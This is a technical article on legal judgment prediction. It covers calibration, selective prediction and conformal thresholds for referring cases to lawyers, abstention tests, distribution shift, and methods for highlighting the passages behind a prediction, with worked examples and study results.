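
The best training method penalized the model for being more confident about a case with a larger error than about one with a smaller error. If the model gave 90% to a wrong prediction and 60% to a right one, the penalty was the square of the difference, 0.09. This improved the ranking of predictions by confidence without reducing accuracy. Adding ECE to the training objective made both the ranking and accuracy worse, probably because ECE changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce through gradual adjustments.

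### Models compared with lawyers

Semo and colleagues also compared a model's confidence with people's. Final-year law students and legal experts from the company that ran the study read 200 class-action complaints, predicted whether the plaintiffs would win and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right 53% of the time, with an ECE of 0.175. Longformer was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.051 before temperature scaling and 0.023 after.

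The people were confident (a rating of 4 or 5) about 45 cases and got 27 right. Most of their mistakes were predictions that the plaintiff would win. They made 33 such predictions, and only 18 were correct.

This doesn't show that practising lawyers are worse calibrated than a model. Somebody has to decide which probability a rating of 4 out of 5 stands for. Semo and colleagues also acknowledge that low accuracy may explain much of the participants' ECE. The question was unusual too, because nearly all the "wins" in the data were settlements, and a lawyer asked who will win may not be thinking about settlements.

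*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a high probability can be reliable. The researchers used 102,721 US civil cases, training a model on older cases and testing it on newer ones. At each filing, the model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only documents already on the record. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement.

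When the model gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time. Equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast, and some of these forecasts followed earlier rulings in the same case that had already made the result clearer. One case can also contribute many of the 140,000 test documents, so the 97% is based on fewer separate disputes than documents. Still, a lawyer could have had these forecasts before the case ended.

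### Confidence stated by language models

On Saka's balanced sample of 200 Strasbourg cases, Claude Opus 4.8's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.158 and a Brier score of 0.197. GPT-5.5 was worse on both measures, at 0.205 and 0.207. Both ECEs are well above what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance in a sample of this size, and both Brier scores are better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

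Saka also had the models score each paragraph separately and averaged the scores. This cut GPT-5.5's ECE to 0.125, but its Brier score worsened slightly to 0.212. A supplier who quotes only the ECE could present this change as a clear improvement. Because only half of the sampled cases were violations, none of these figures measures how well the models' probabilities would fit an ordinary set of judgments.

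John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, looked at confident mistakes. In early 2026 they gave three consumer AI services 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. These are the shares of all 60 scenarios in which the service was wrong with a score of 9 or 10:

| Service | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
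| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 31.7% |

The services did worst on ten scenarios about a 2018 change to the law, where accuracy was between 50% and 70%. John and colleagues suggest that the much larger number of older judgments may outweigh the new rule, though their test gave them no way to look inside the models.

These percentages reflect both accuracy and calibration, because a service that gets more answers wrong has more chances to be confidently wrong. Assessing calibration separately requires knowing how often answers with a confidence score of 9 or 10 are correct. Each service was also instructed to act like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised its confidence scores.

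In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued US Supreme Court case from the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before that term, so the decisions could not have been in their original training data. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual metrics made them look better than they were. Developers have released stronger models since, and without a new test, a lawyer can't tell whether their confidence is more or less reliable.

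### Different reliability for different groups

A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose it makes 100 predictions about men's cases and 100 about women's, all with 80% confidence, and gets 90 of the men's and 70 of the women's right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its stated confidence, but lawyers in the women's cases would trust it too much.

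In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) examined differences between groups in data from the Strasbourg court and the top courts of the United States, Switzerland and China. They concluded that models often make overconfident predictions for the groups on which they perform best. Part of the evidence is weak, because one of their two measures seems to grow with the number of cases in a group. In the Chinese data, that measure was 12.5 times as high for men as for women, and there were 11.5 times as many men.

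Refinement doesn't have this problem. The table gives it out of 100, so 50 is guessing and lower is better:

| Group | Macro-F1 | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases in French | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Swiss cases in German | 68.8 | 20.9 |
| Swiss cases in Italian | 64.1 | 18.5 |
| Strasbourg cases against Central and Eastern European states | 50.3 | 10.3 |
| Strasbourg cases against other European states | 43.8 | 27.6 |

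Santosh and Chowdhury found that, in the Swiss data, the language with the best predictions had the least informative confidence. In the Strasbourg data, by contrast, a lawyer suing a Western European government would get both worse predictions and less warning about which ones were wrong. Neither measure shows whether outcomes given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time in each group, so a supplier would still have to check calibration separately for each.

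Methods for reducing bias can make these differences worse. On the Strasbourg data, training the network to represent different groups in similar ways narrowed the performance gap between age groups, but it made confidence less reliable overall and widened the gaps in reliability. Showing the model equal numbers of cases from each group during training improved both performance and reliability on the same data, for age groups and for respondent states, but it did not help consistently on the other courts' data.

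### When the judges disagree

So far, the court's decision has counted as the right answer. This gives a 4–3 decision the same label as a 7–0 decision, although a lawyer would call the first a close case. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes on 17,604 alleged violations in about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. Only around 7% of the votes were split, and in those, often only one judge dissented.

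Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's probabilities match the judges' votes. Their measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each outcome and the share of judges who voted for it. With two outcomes, this equals the difference for either one. If four of seven judges find a violation, the share is 57%, so a model that gives a violation a 95% probability has a DistCE of 0.38.

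They tested LEGAL-BERT before and after temperature scaling. All figures are out of 100, and lower is better:

| | Unanimous votes (1,463) | Split votes (112) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before | 23.3 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| ECE after | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| DistCE before | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| DistCE after | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the ordinary calibration error but moved the probabilities further from the votes overall. It pulled them towards 50%, closer to split votes but further from unanimous ones, which made up 93% of the total.

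DistCE can be lower for an overconfident model than for a well-calibrated one, so its increase is not a good reason to avoid temperature scaling. Suppose the judges are sure to be unanimous and, given the facts, there is a 70% chance that they will find a violation. A model that predicts 70% has an expected DistCE of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. A model that predicts 100% has an expected DistCE of only 0.30, although it ignores the 30% chance that the judges will find no violation.

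The share of judges who will vote for a violation also differs from the chance that the court will find one. If each of seven judges independently had a 5-in-7 chance of voting for a violation, the expected share would be 71%, but a majority would find a violation 89% of the time. Real judges discuss the case and influence each other, so the real figure would not be exactly 89%. A client deciding whether to settle needs the chance of winning, while a lawyer considering whether a dissent might support a later challenge would want the expected vote.

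LEGAL-BERT performed worse on split votes than on unanimous ones, with scores of 54 and 69 on a version of F1 that concentrates on the articles in dispute. But among the split cases, a case's difficulty for the model barely correlated with how divided the judges were. Training the model on the vote shares instead of the final results reduced DistCE only from 26.2 to 25.8.

A probability near 50% can mean that the model lacks information or that the case could reasonably go either way. More facts might help only if the model lacks information. Lera and colleagues compared a model that used only basic details with one that also used the text of the filings, similar past cases and the records of the judges and law firms. When the two disagreed about the most predictable cases, the fuller model was right 90% of the time, but it had no advantage in the least predictable cases. The researchers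 could not tell whether the law left those results open or the parties knew something that was not in the record.

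## When the system should decline and refer the case to a person

In selective prediction, a program that predicts court decisions answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. How well this works is measured by coverage, the share of cases the program answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

The 20 employment claims from the calibration example show how the two are linked:

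| Program answers if its confidence is | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 20 | 100% | 7 | 35% |
| Over 70% | 10 | 50% | 3 | 30% |
| Over 90% | 5 | 25% | 1 | 20% |

Raising the confidence threshold reduces the error rate only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If the confidence figures were random, raising the threshold would reduce coverage and leave the error rate at about 35%.

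Santosh and colleagues also trained classifiers with "abstain" as an extra output, so that they would learn when to decline. These classifiers were about as accurate as the others but worse at choosing which cases to decline. Overconfidence was greater for the articles of the Convention that states violate most often, so one threshold for all articles would be too lenient for some.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

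The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let $e$ be the chance that the program's answer is wrong, $C_m$ the cost of a mistake and $C_r$ the cost of having a person review the case. An automatic answer costs $e \times C_m$ on average, and a referral costs $C_r$. The program should therefore answer only if

$$e \times C_m < C_r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad e < \frac{C_r}{C_m}$$

Suppose a legal advice centre pays a lawyer €150 to review an application, and a wrong answer costs €3,000. The ratio is 5%, so the program should answer only if its chance of error is below 5%:

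| Confidence | Expected cost of answering | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | €90 | €150 | Answer |
| 92% | €240 | €150 | Refer |
| 60% | €1,200 | €150 | Refer |

Under Chow's rule, the program refers a case to a person when the probability that its prediction is wrong exceeds the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need an exact probability to apply the rule. If the ratio is 0.2, a probability of 0.88 for the predicted outcome leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The probabilities therefore have to be most accurate near the threshold. If a review costs more than half as much as a mistake, the program should never refer a case, because the likelier of two outcomes is wrong at most half the time.

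Wrongly predicting a violation and wrongly predicting no violation rarely cost the same. Suppose a person wrongly told they have no case loses €6,000, a person wrongly told they have a good case wastes €1,000, and a lawyer's review costs €150. If $p$ is the probability of a violation, the program should answer "no violation" only if the expected loss, $p \times 6{,}000$, is below €150, which means $p$ is under 2.5%. It should answer "violation" only if $(1-p) \times 1{,}000$ is below €150, which means $p$ is over 85%. It should refer all other cases to a lawyer.

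The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the lawyer would get 10% of the referred cases wrong, a referral costs $C_r + 0.1 \times C_m$, and the 5% limit in the first example rises to 15%. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. If correcting for a different base rate lowers a prediction's probability from 97% to 78%, answering costs about €650 on average, not €90.

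### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction sets the thresholds from the model's past results, so it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be correct. For each case it returns a set of possible outcomes. If the set contains only "violation" or only "no violation", the program gives that answer. If it contains both, a person decides. Saka used a version with a separate limit for each outcome:

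1. Collect cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on, called the calibration set, and choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. Suppose there are nine violations and nine non-violations, and $\alpha$ is 10%.
2. Measure how badly the model's probability of a violation, $s$, fits each case. The misfit is $1-s$ if the case was a violation and $s$ if it was not.
3. For each outcome, sort the $n$ misfits from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.9, or the ninth, which is the largest.
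4. For a new case, put an outcome in the set if its misfit is no larger than the limit for that outcome.

Suppose the lowest probability of a violation the model gave to any of the nine violations was 0.55, so the limit for "violation" is 0.45. The highest it gave to any non-violation was 0.80, so the limit for "no violation" is 0.80.

| Probability of a violation | "Violation" in the set (0.55 or more) | "No violation" in the set (0.80 or less) | Result |
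|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Yes | No | Answer "violation" |
| 0.65 | Yes | Yes | Refer |
| 0.30 | No | Yes | Answer "no violation" |

This works because, if the new case really is a violation and comes from the same source as the nine old ones, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest misfit. The set leaves out the true outcome only if the new case has the largest misfit, which happens one time in ten. Statisticians call cases exchangeable if their order makes no difference in this way. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) explains that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the cases are exchangeable.

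However, this guarantee covers all cases, including those the program refers, so a lawyer would be wrong to read "95% guaranteed" as the accuracy of the program's answers. A set with both outcomes always contains the true one, so all the misses fall on the cases the program answers. If it answers 30 cases out of 100 and misses the true outcome in 5, its sets are right 95% of the time but its answers only 83% of the time. In one of Saka's tests, a basic conformal system with a 95% target answered 29% of cases, and 85.9% of its answers were right.

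When a model gives one probability for two possible outcomes, conformal prediction amounts to choosing two thresholds, so it cannot separate easy cases from hard ones any better than the model can. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) compared it with ordinary confidence thresholds on questions where several LLMs had debated and agreed on a wrong answer. The paper reports that conformal prediction flagged 81.9% of these mistakes and the ordinary thresholds about 80%. The conformal rule settled only 6.2% of law questions and left the rest to people. About 90% of its early answers on law questions were right.

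### Combining evidence in Strasbourg cases

Some legal-AI products and articles promote the idea that combining several mathematical methods for weighing evidence improves a program's predictions. Saka tested this on the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) cases described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or a word-count model estimated the probability of a violation from each paragraph of the facts, and formulas then combined these estimates into one probability for the case.

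The combination did not help the program rank cases. GPT-5.5's AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.783, and the AUROCs for Claude and the word counts hardly changed. The combination also made the probabilities much less well calibrated. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.158 to 0.457.

An elderly man had a child with a married woman and saw the child regularly until the mother wanted to move abroad. The national courts rejected his paternity claim as too late, without considering why he had waited or what was best for the child. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Given the whole case, Claude estimated a 70% chance of a violation. It also scored each of the nine paragraphs separately, and those about the national courts' refusal to consider his circumstances scored highest.

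The formula started from the base rate of 89.8%, or odds of 8.8 to 1. It then multiplied the odds by a factor for each paragraph, which was the odds implied by the paragraph's score divided by 8.8:

| Paragraph | Claude's score | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 3.67 |
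| 9 | 0.92 | 1.31 |

A factor below 1 counts against a violation. Claude had scored every paragraph above 0.5, but under the formula any score below 0.898 counted as evidence for the state. The final odds of a violation were 0.14 to 1, a probability of 12%.

Treating 0.5 as neutral would have caused the opposite problem. Starting from even odds, the nine scores would multiply to about five million to one, because the formula treats each paragraph as independent evidence even when several describe the same events. Saka reduced this double counting by weakening the combined evidence as the number of paragraphs grows. For nine paragraphs, the adjusted formula takes the cube root of the product of the factors, which gives 69%. A plain average of the scores also worked in this case, giving 79%.

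Another method, Dempster–Shafer theory, can assign part of each paragraph's weight to "don't know". Saka found that it had an AUROC of 0.541 with word counts, barely better than guessing. When it predicted a single outcome, it was wrong about three quarters of the time, and he removed it from the later tests.

Saka argues that combining evidence is still useful for deciding which cases to refer. On the balanced sample of 200 cases, the share of mistakes that went to a person rose from about 68% for the LLMs alone to about 87% with the combined evidence. But the combined system also referred far more cases, and sending 79% of cases to a person at random would catch 79% of the mistakes. The answers themselves got worse. Dividing Saka's figure for wrong answers by the share of cases answered gives these approximate results:

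| System | Cases answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 51% | 14% |
| Claude with combined evidence | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with combined evidence | 22% | 20% |

### What the tuned system achieved

Saka then built an improved system. It used the adjusted formula, corrected the probabilities and set a separate threshold for each outcome. The thresholds let the program answer as many cases as possible while keeping the estimated error rate of its answers, with a margin for chance, below 5%. He split the 1,000 cases at random into 500 for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing, and repeated this 200 times:

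| System | Cases answered | Accuracy of answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all cases | Mistakes sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conformal system | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 72.1% |
| Tuned system | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 96.3% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the tuned system would answer 140 and get four or five of them wrong. People would have to decide the other 860.

The tuned system appears to have used word counts rather than an LLM. Claude and GPT-5.5 scored only the 200 cases in the balanced sample, so they could not have supplied the scores for all 1,000. The 96.8% accuracy is therefore not evidence of how well an LLM would select the right cases to decline.

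The base rate also makes the result look better than it is. Violations made up 89.8% of the cases, so a program that answered "violation" for 140 cases chosen at random would get about 126 right. The tuned system would get 135 or 136 right, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than 96.8% suggests. Saka's figures also imply that the tuned system would get about 12–14% of cases wrong if it had to answer them all, while always answering "violation" would get only 10.2% wrong. The system can pick out some easy cases, but it doesn't predict the rest well.

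The 5% limit was not reliable for non-violations, mainly because there were too few of them. Their error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the random splits, compared with 1.5% for violations. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 answers without a mistake, because a program with a 5% error rate has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of giving 59 right answers in a row. Half of Saka's cases contain only about 51 non-violations. Even a whole year of the Court's judgments would barely be enough. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026), 816 of the 914 judgments in 2025 found at least one violation, which leaves 98.

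This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the system to advise applicants, because they may give up after a wrong "no violation" prediction. Saka acknowledges this gap and says that a system in real use would need more calibration cases or a less strict limit for non-violations.

The test was also easier than real use because the splits were random. The word-count model was trained on older cases, but the 1,000 test cases all came from 2017 to 2019, and each split mixed those years. A court would have to set the thresholds on past cases and apply them to future ones. All the cases had ended in a judgment. From January to October 2026, the Court decided 26,894 applications, only 3,687 of them by judgment, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026). It declared the others inadmissible or struck them out, and Saka's results don't show how the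 system would handle those.

Saka advises buyers to be sceptical of suppliers who promise better predictions and to look instead for automation with a certified error limit. That advice may suit his employer, the legal-AI company JudicialMind. But he also reports that two leading LLMs did no better than word counts at ranking cases, a finding that is unlikely to help sell an expensive product. A buyer could ask for the same test on later cases, with separate results for each outcome.

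### When none of the options is right

A classifier that can output only "violation" or "no violation" has no correct output for an application filed too late. Researchers can test whether a model detects such problems by removing the correct answer from a list of options.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir did this with CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. When American judges cite a case, they often add its holding, the legal point it decided, in brackets. Each question in CaseHOLD hides a holding and asks the model to choose it from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. All the questions had a sixth option, "none of these". He tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option, and six generative LLMs:

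| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | LLM | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | LLM | 65.1% | 7.7% |
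| GPT-6 Luna | LLM | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev chose a wrong holding least often when the right one was missing, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. pplx-decider's probability of "none" better separated questions with a right answer from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with Jev's 0.784. A user could make pplx-decider more cautious by lowering the probability of "none" at which it declines. Gemini 3.8 Flash still did better, recognising 62.2% of the questions without a right answer, compared with 57.7% for pplx-decider when its threshold was set so that it wrongly declined as often as Gemini.

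Asking an LLM how sure it is doesn't reliably reveal when none of the holdings it can choose from is right. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding even though none of the options was right.

Demir also had two models check each other. Gemini's answer counted only if pplx-decider gave the same one, and a person reviewed the rest. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary review, the check is worthwhile when

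$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$$

This is true for any $k$ above about 1.1, ignoring the small cost of running the second model. A false citation in a court filing can lead to a fine, so most lawyers would probably accept the extra reviews. Demir knows of no estimate of the real value of $k$ and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the supplier, should choose the threshold.

The LLMs in this test were mostly cheap models run at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. Finding a holding is also a different task from predicting a decision. But the weakness also appears in medicine. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports that Jev's accuracy fell from about 78% to 66% when the right answer was "none". When Jev could abstain on ordinary questions, it did so less than 5% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed.

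*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without a lawyer may leave out important facts because they don't know that these matter. It cites a 2025 study in which LLMs answered anyway 41.1% of the time, assuming the missing details without saying so. Another 2025 study found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes and found that GPT-4o noticed missing evidence 72.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54.4%. However, GPT-4o also declined 13.4% of questions that came with complete information, compared with 4.5% for Qwen3-32B. Those results are for older models and may not hold for current ones.

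For facts that every application needs, such as the date of the last national decision, a required form field is safer than relying on the model to detect when they are missing.

### When new cases differ from old ones

The conformal guarantee depends on new cases being exchangeable with those in the calibration set. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is limited if the model's errors on new cases follow nearly the same pattern as its errors on old ones. But a court cannot measure how much the two patterns differ until it knows the outcomes of the new cases.

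The mix of cases can change even if the law does not. Suppose the prediction set contains the true outcome for 95% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. If 80% of cases are routine, the overall rate is 90%. If only 40% are routine, it falls to 80%, although the model is no worse at either kind. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the average can also hide the problem, because a system can reach its 90% target by being right about every familiar type of case and wrong about every new type.

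Separate limits for each outcome protect the guarantee against a change in the base rate, as long as violations and non-violations each look the same as before. They don't protect the accuracy of the answers. Suppose the system answers "violation" for 60% of real violations and, by mistake, for 10% of non-violations:

| | 900 violations, 100 non-violations | 500 violations, 500 non-violations |
|---|---|---|
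| Right "violation" answers | 540 | 300 |
| Wrong "violation" answers | 10 | 50 |
| Share of these answers that are wrong | 1.8% | 14.3% |

The miss rate for non-violations is 10% in both columns, as guaranteed, but a "violation" answer is eight times as likely to be wrong in the second column.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks, with limits set on data from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and tested on later data. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but the actual rate ranged from 12% to 100%. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which systems would fail. Models that relied heavily on a single feature tended to fail worst, which is a reason to worry about a legal classifier that depends on one cue. However,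 the link was strong only for models built from sequences of decision trees, not for neural networks.

Legal data can change a great deal too. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, a classifier trained on Ukrainian decisions from 2008 to 2013 had a macro-F1 of 68 on cases from that period but 41 on cases from 2022 to 2026, after the full-scale Russian invasion. The study did not test conformal prediction, but there would have been little reason to trust thresholds set before the war on cases decided afterwards.

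A court or law firm can look for errors in the system's confident answers by sending people a random sample of the cases it would have answered, along with those it refers. The reviewers should decide each case without seeing the system's answer. If they check only the referred cases, they won't find out when the confident answers start to go wrong.

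## Highlighting the passages that drove a prediction

A lawyer who reviews a referred case, or checks a sample of the program's confident answers, will want to see which facts a prediction rests on. A classifier such as BERT does not record this, so a separate calculation is needed to identify the words or paragraphs that mattered. The system then highlights these passages, which researchers call the rationale.

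### Four ways to choose the passages

Some networks already compute something that looks like an explanation. They give each word a score $s_t$, convert the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and base the prediction on the weighted average of the words' representations $h_t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The system can highlight the words with the largest weights. But by this stage the network has mixed information from the surrounding words into each $h_t$, so a large weight on one word may reflect the content of another. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a film review that a network scored 0.01, or strongly negative, with the most attention on the word "waste". They found other weights that put the most attention on "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the original weights typically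 changed the score by only 0.006. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) points out that Jain and Wallace searched for the alternative weights separately for each text, so a trained model might never produce them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the score depended on "waste".

Integrated gradients measure how the output responds to the input. The calculation starts from a blank text $x'$, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves towards the real text $x$ in small steps. At each step it measures how much the output $f$ would change if one input number changed slightly. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in that number:

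$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide the whole change in the output among the inputs. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5% of the exact answer, but how to choose the blank text is still an open question.

The method also doesn't show how facts combine. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, acknowledges this limit. Suppose two models take the same two inputs, a long detention and the lack of a court order, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. One model multiplies them, so it outputs 1 only if both are present. The other adds half of each. If both facts are present, both models output 1, and integrated gradients give each fact 0.5 in both models. But if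 there was a court order, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's to 0.5, a difference a lawyer would need to know when deciding which fact to contest.

LIME hides random parts of the text, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a simple model to the results, such as a sum with one weight per word. It needs only inputs and outputs, so it can also work on an LLM that runs on a company's servers, although answers that vary between runs would add noise. As with other kinds of masking, the model being explained may react to the gaps rather than to the missing words. A simple sum also can't capture the effect of facts that matter only in combination.

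A learned mask gives each word a number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and blends the word $x_i$ with a blank $b_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, b_i$$

MaRC, the version in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025), adjusts the mask for each text. It searches for a small set of neighbouring words such that the model stays confident when given only those words and becomes less confident when given only the rest. Its weakness is that a $\lambda$ of, say, 0.4 gives the model a mixture of a word and a blank. Such mixtures never occur in real text, so the search may find a mask that exploits the model's odd reactions to them.

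### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at a highlight, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the highlight.

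Checking whether highlights improve users' decisions also can't show whether the highlights reflect the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions.

Highlights that match human judgement better can be less faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on a classifier of film reviews. Attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.42 against 0.28. But deleting the words LIME chose reduced the model's confidence more, by 0.19 compared with 0.13 for attention. A user choosing by eye would probably have picked attention, even though it was less faithful on the deletion test.

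### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in a three-paragraph case

The usual tests of faithfulness remove text and see what happens. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model gives its predicted outcome after reading the whole text, $p(R)$ the probability after reading only the rationale, and $p(x \setminus R)$ the probability after reading everything else. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R)$$

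Sufficiency should be low, because a good rationale supports the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the rationale. Take an invented case:

1. The applicant was born in 1984 and is represented by a lawyer in the capital.
2. Police arrested her at a demonstration and held her for six hours.
3. A judge reviewed the arrest the next day and found it lawful.

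The model predicts "no violation". These are the probabilities it gives that outcome:

| Text the model reads | Probability of "no violation" |
|---|---|
| All three paragraphs | 0.90 |
| Paragraph 1 only | 0.86 |
| Paragraph 3 only | 0.54 |
| Paragraphs 2 and 3 | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs 1 and 2 | 0.88 |
| Blank text | 0.50 |

Suppose one system highlights paragraph 1 and another highlights paragraph 3:

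| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Paragraph 3 | 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |

Paragraph 3 is the plausible rationale, since a prompt review by a judge is a reason to find no violation, but the model hardly uses it. The faithful rationale is paragraph 1, which is legally irrelevant but contains the word "represented", one of the spurious cues in the older Strasbourg data.

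These raw differences depend on how confident the model is when it reads nothing. A model that gives "no violation" 0.85 on a blank page would make any rationale look sufficient. Researchers therefore often normalise both measures by the blank-text probability $p(\varnothing)$. As long as the full text gives the highest probability, the normalised versions simplify to

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(R) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus R)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

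Higher is now better for both. Paragraph 1 scores 0.90 and 0.75, and paragraph 3 scores 0.10 and 0.05.

Neither measure is conclusive. Highlighting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency, so methods are comparable only when they highlight similar amounts of text. If two paragraphs both mention the lawyer, deleting either one may not change the prediction, so each will look unimportant. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that unfamiliar gaps in the text also affect both measures. It adds that no dataset contains a neural network's true reasons, so researchers can't check the measures against a right answer.

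### An expert reads the highlights

Namazov and colleagues, whose audit found the wrong labels in older Strasbourg data, also tested whether highlights make sense to a lawyer. They compared two ways of extracting rationales from their LEGAL-BERT classifier, which had an F1 of 0.77 overall, 0.76 on cases about fair trials (Article 6) and 0.83 on cases about private and family life (Article 8).

One was MaRC. The other, ISR, tries seven scoring methods on each case, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and random scores. It keeps the passages whose removal changes the model's output most. The researchers set ISR to pick several unbroken runs of at least five tokens. The table shows how the two did on the automatic tests, along with some of the single methods:

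| Method | NormSuff | NormComp | F1 on rationale only | F1 without rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
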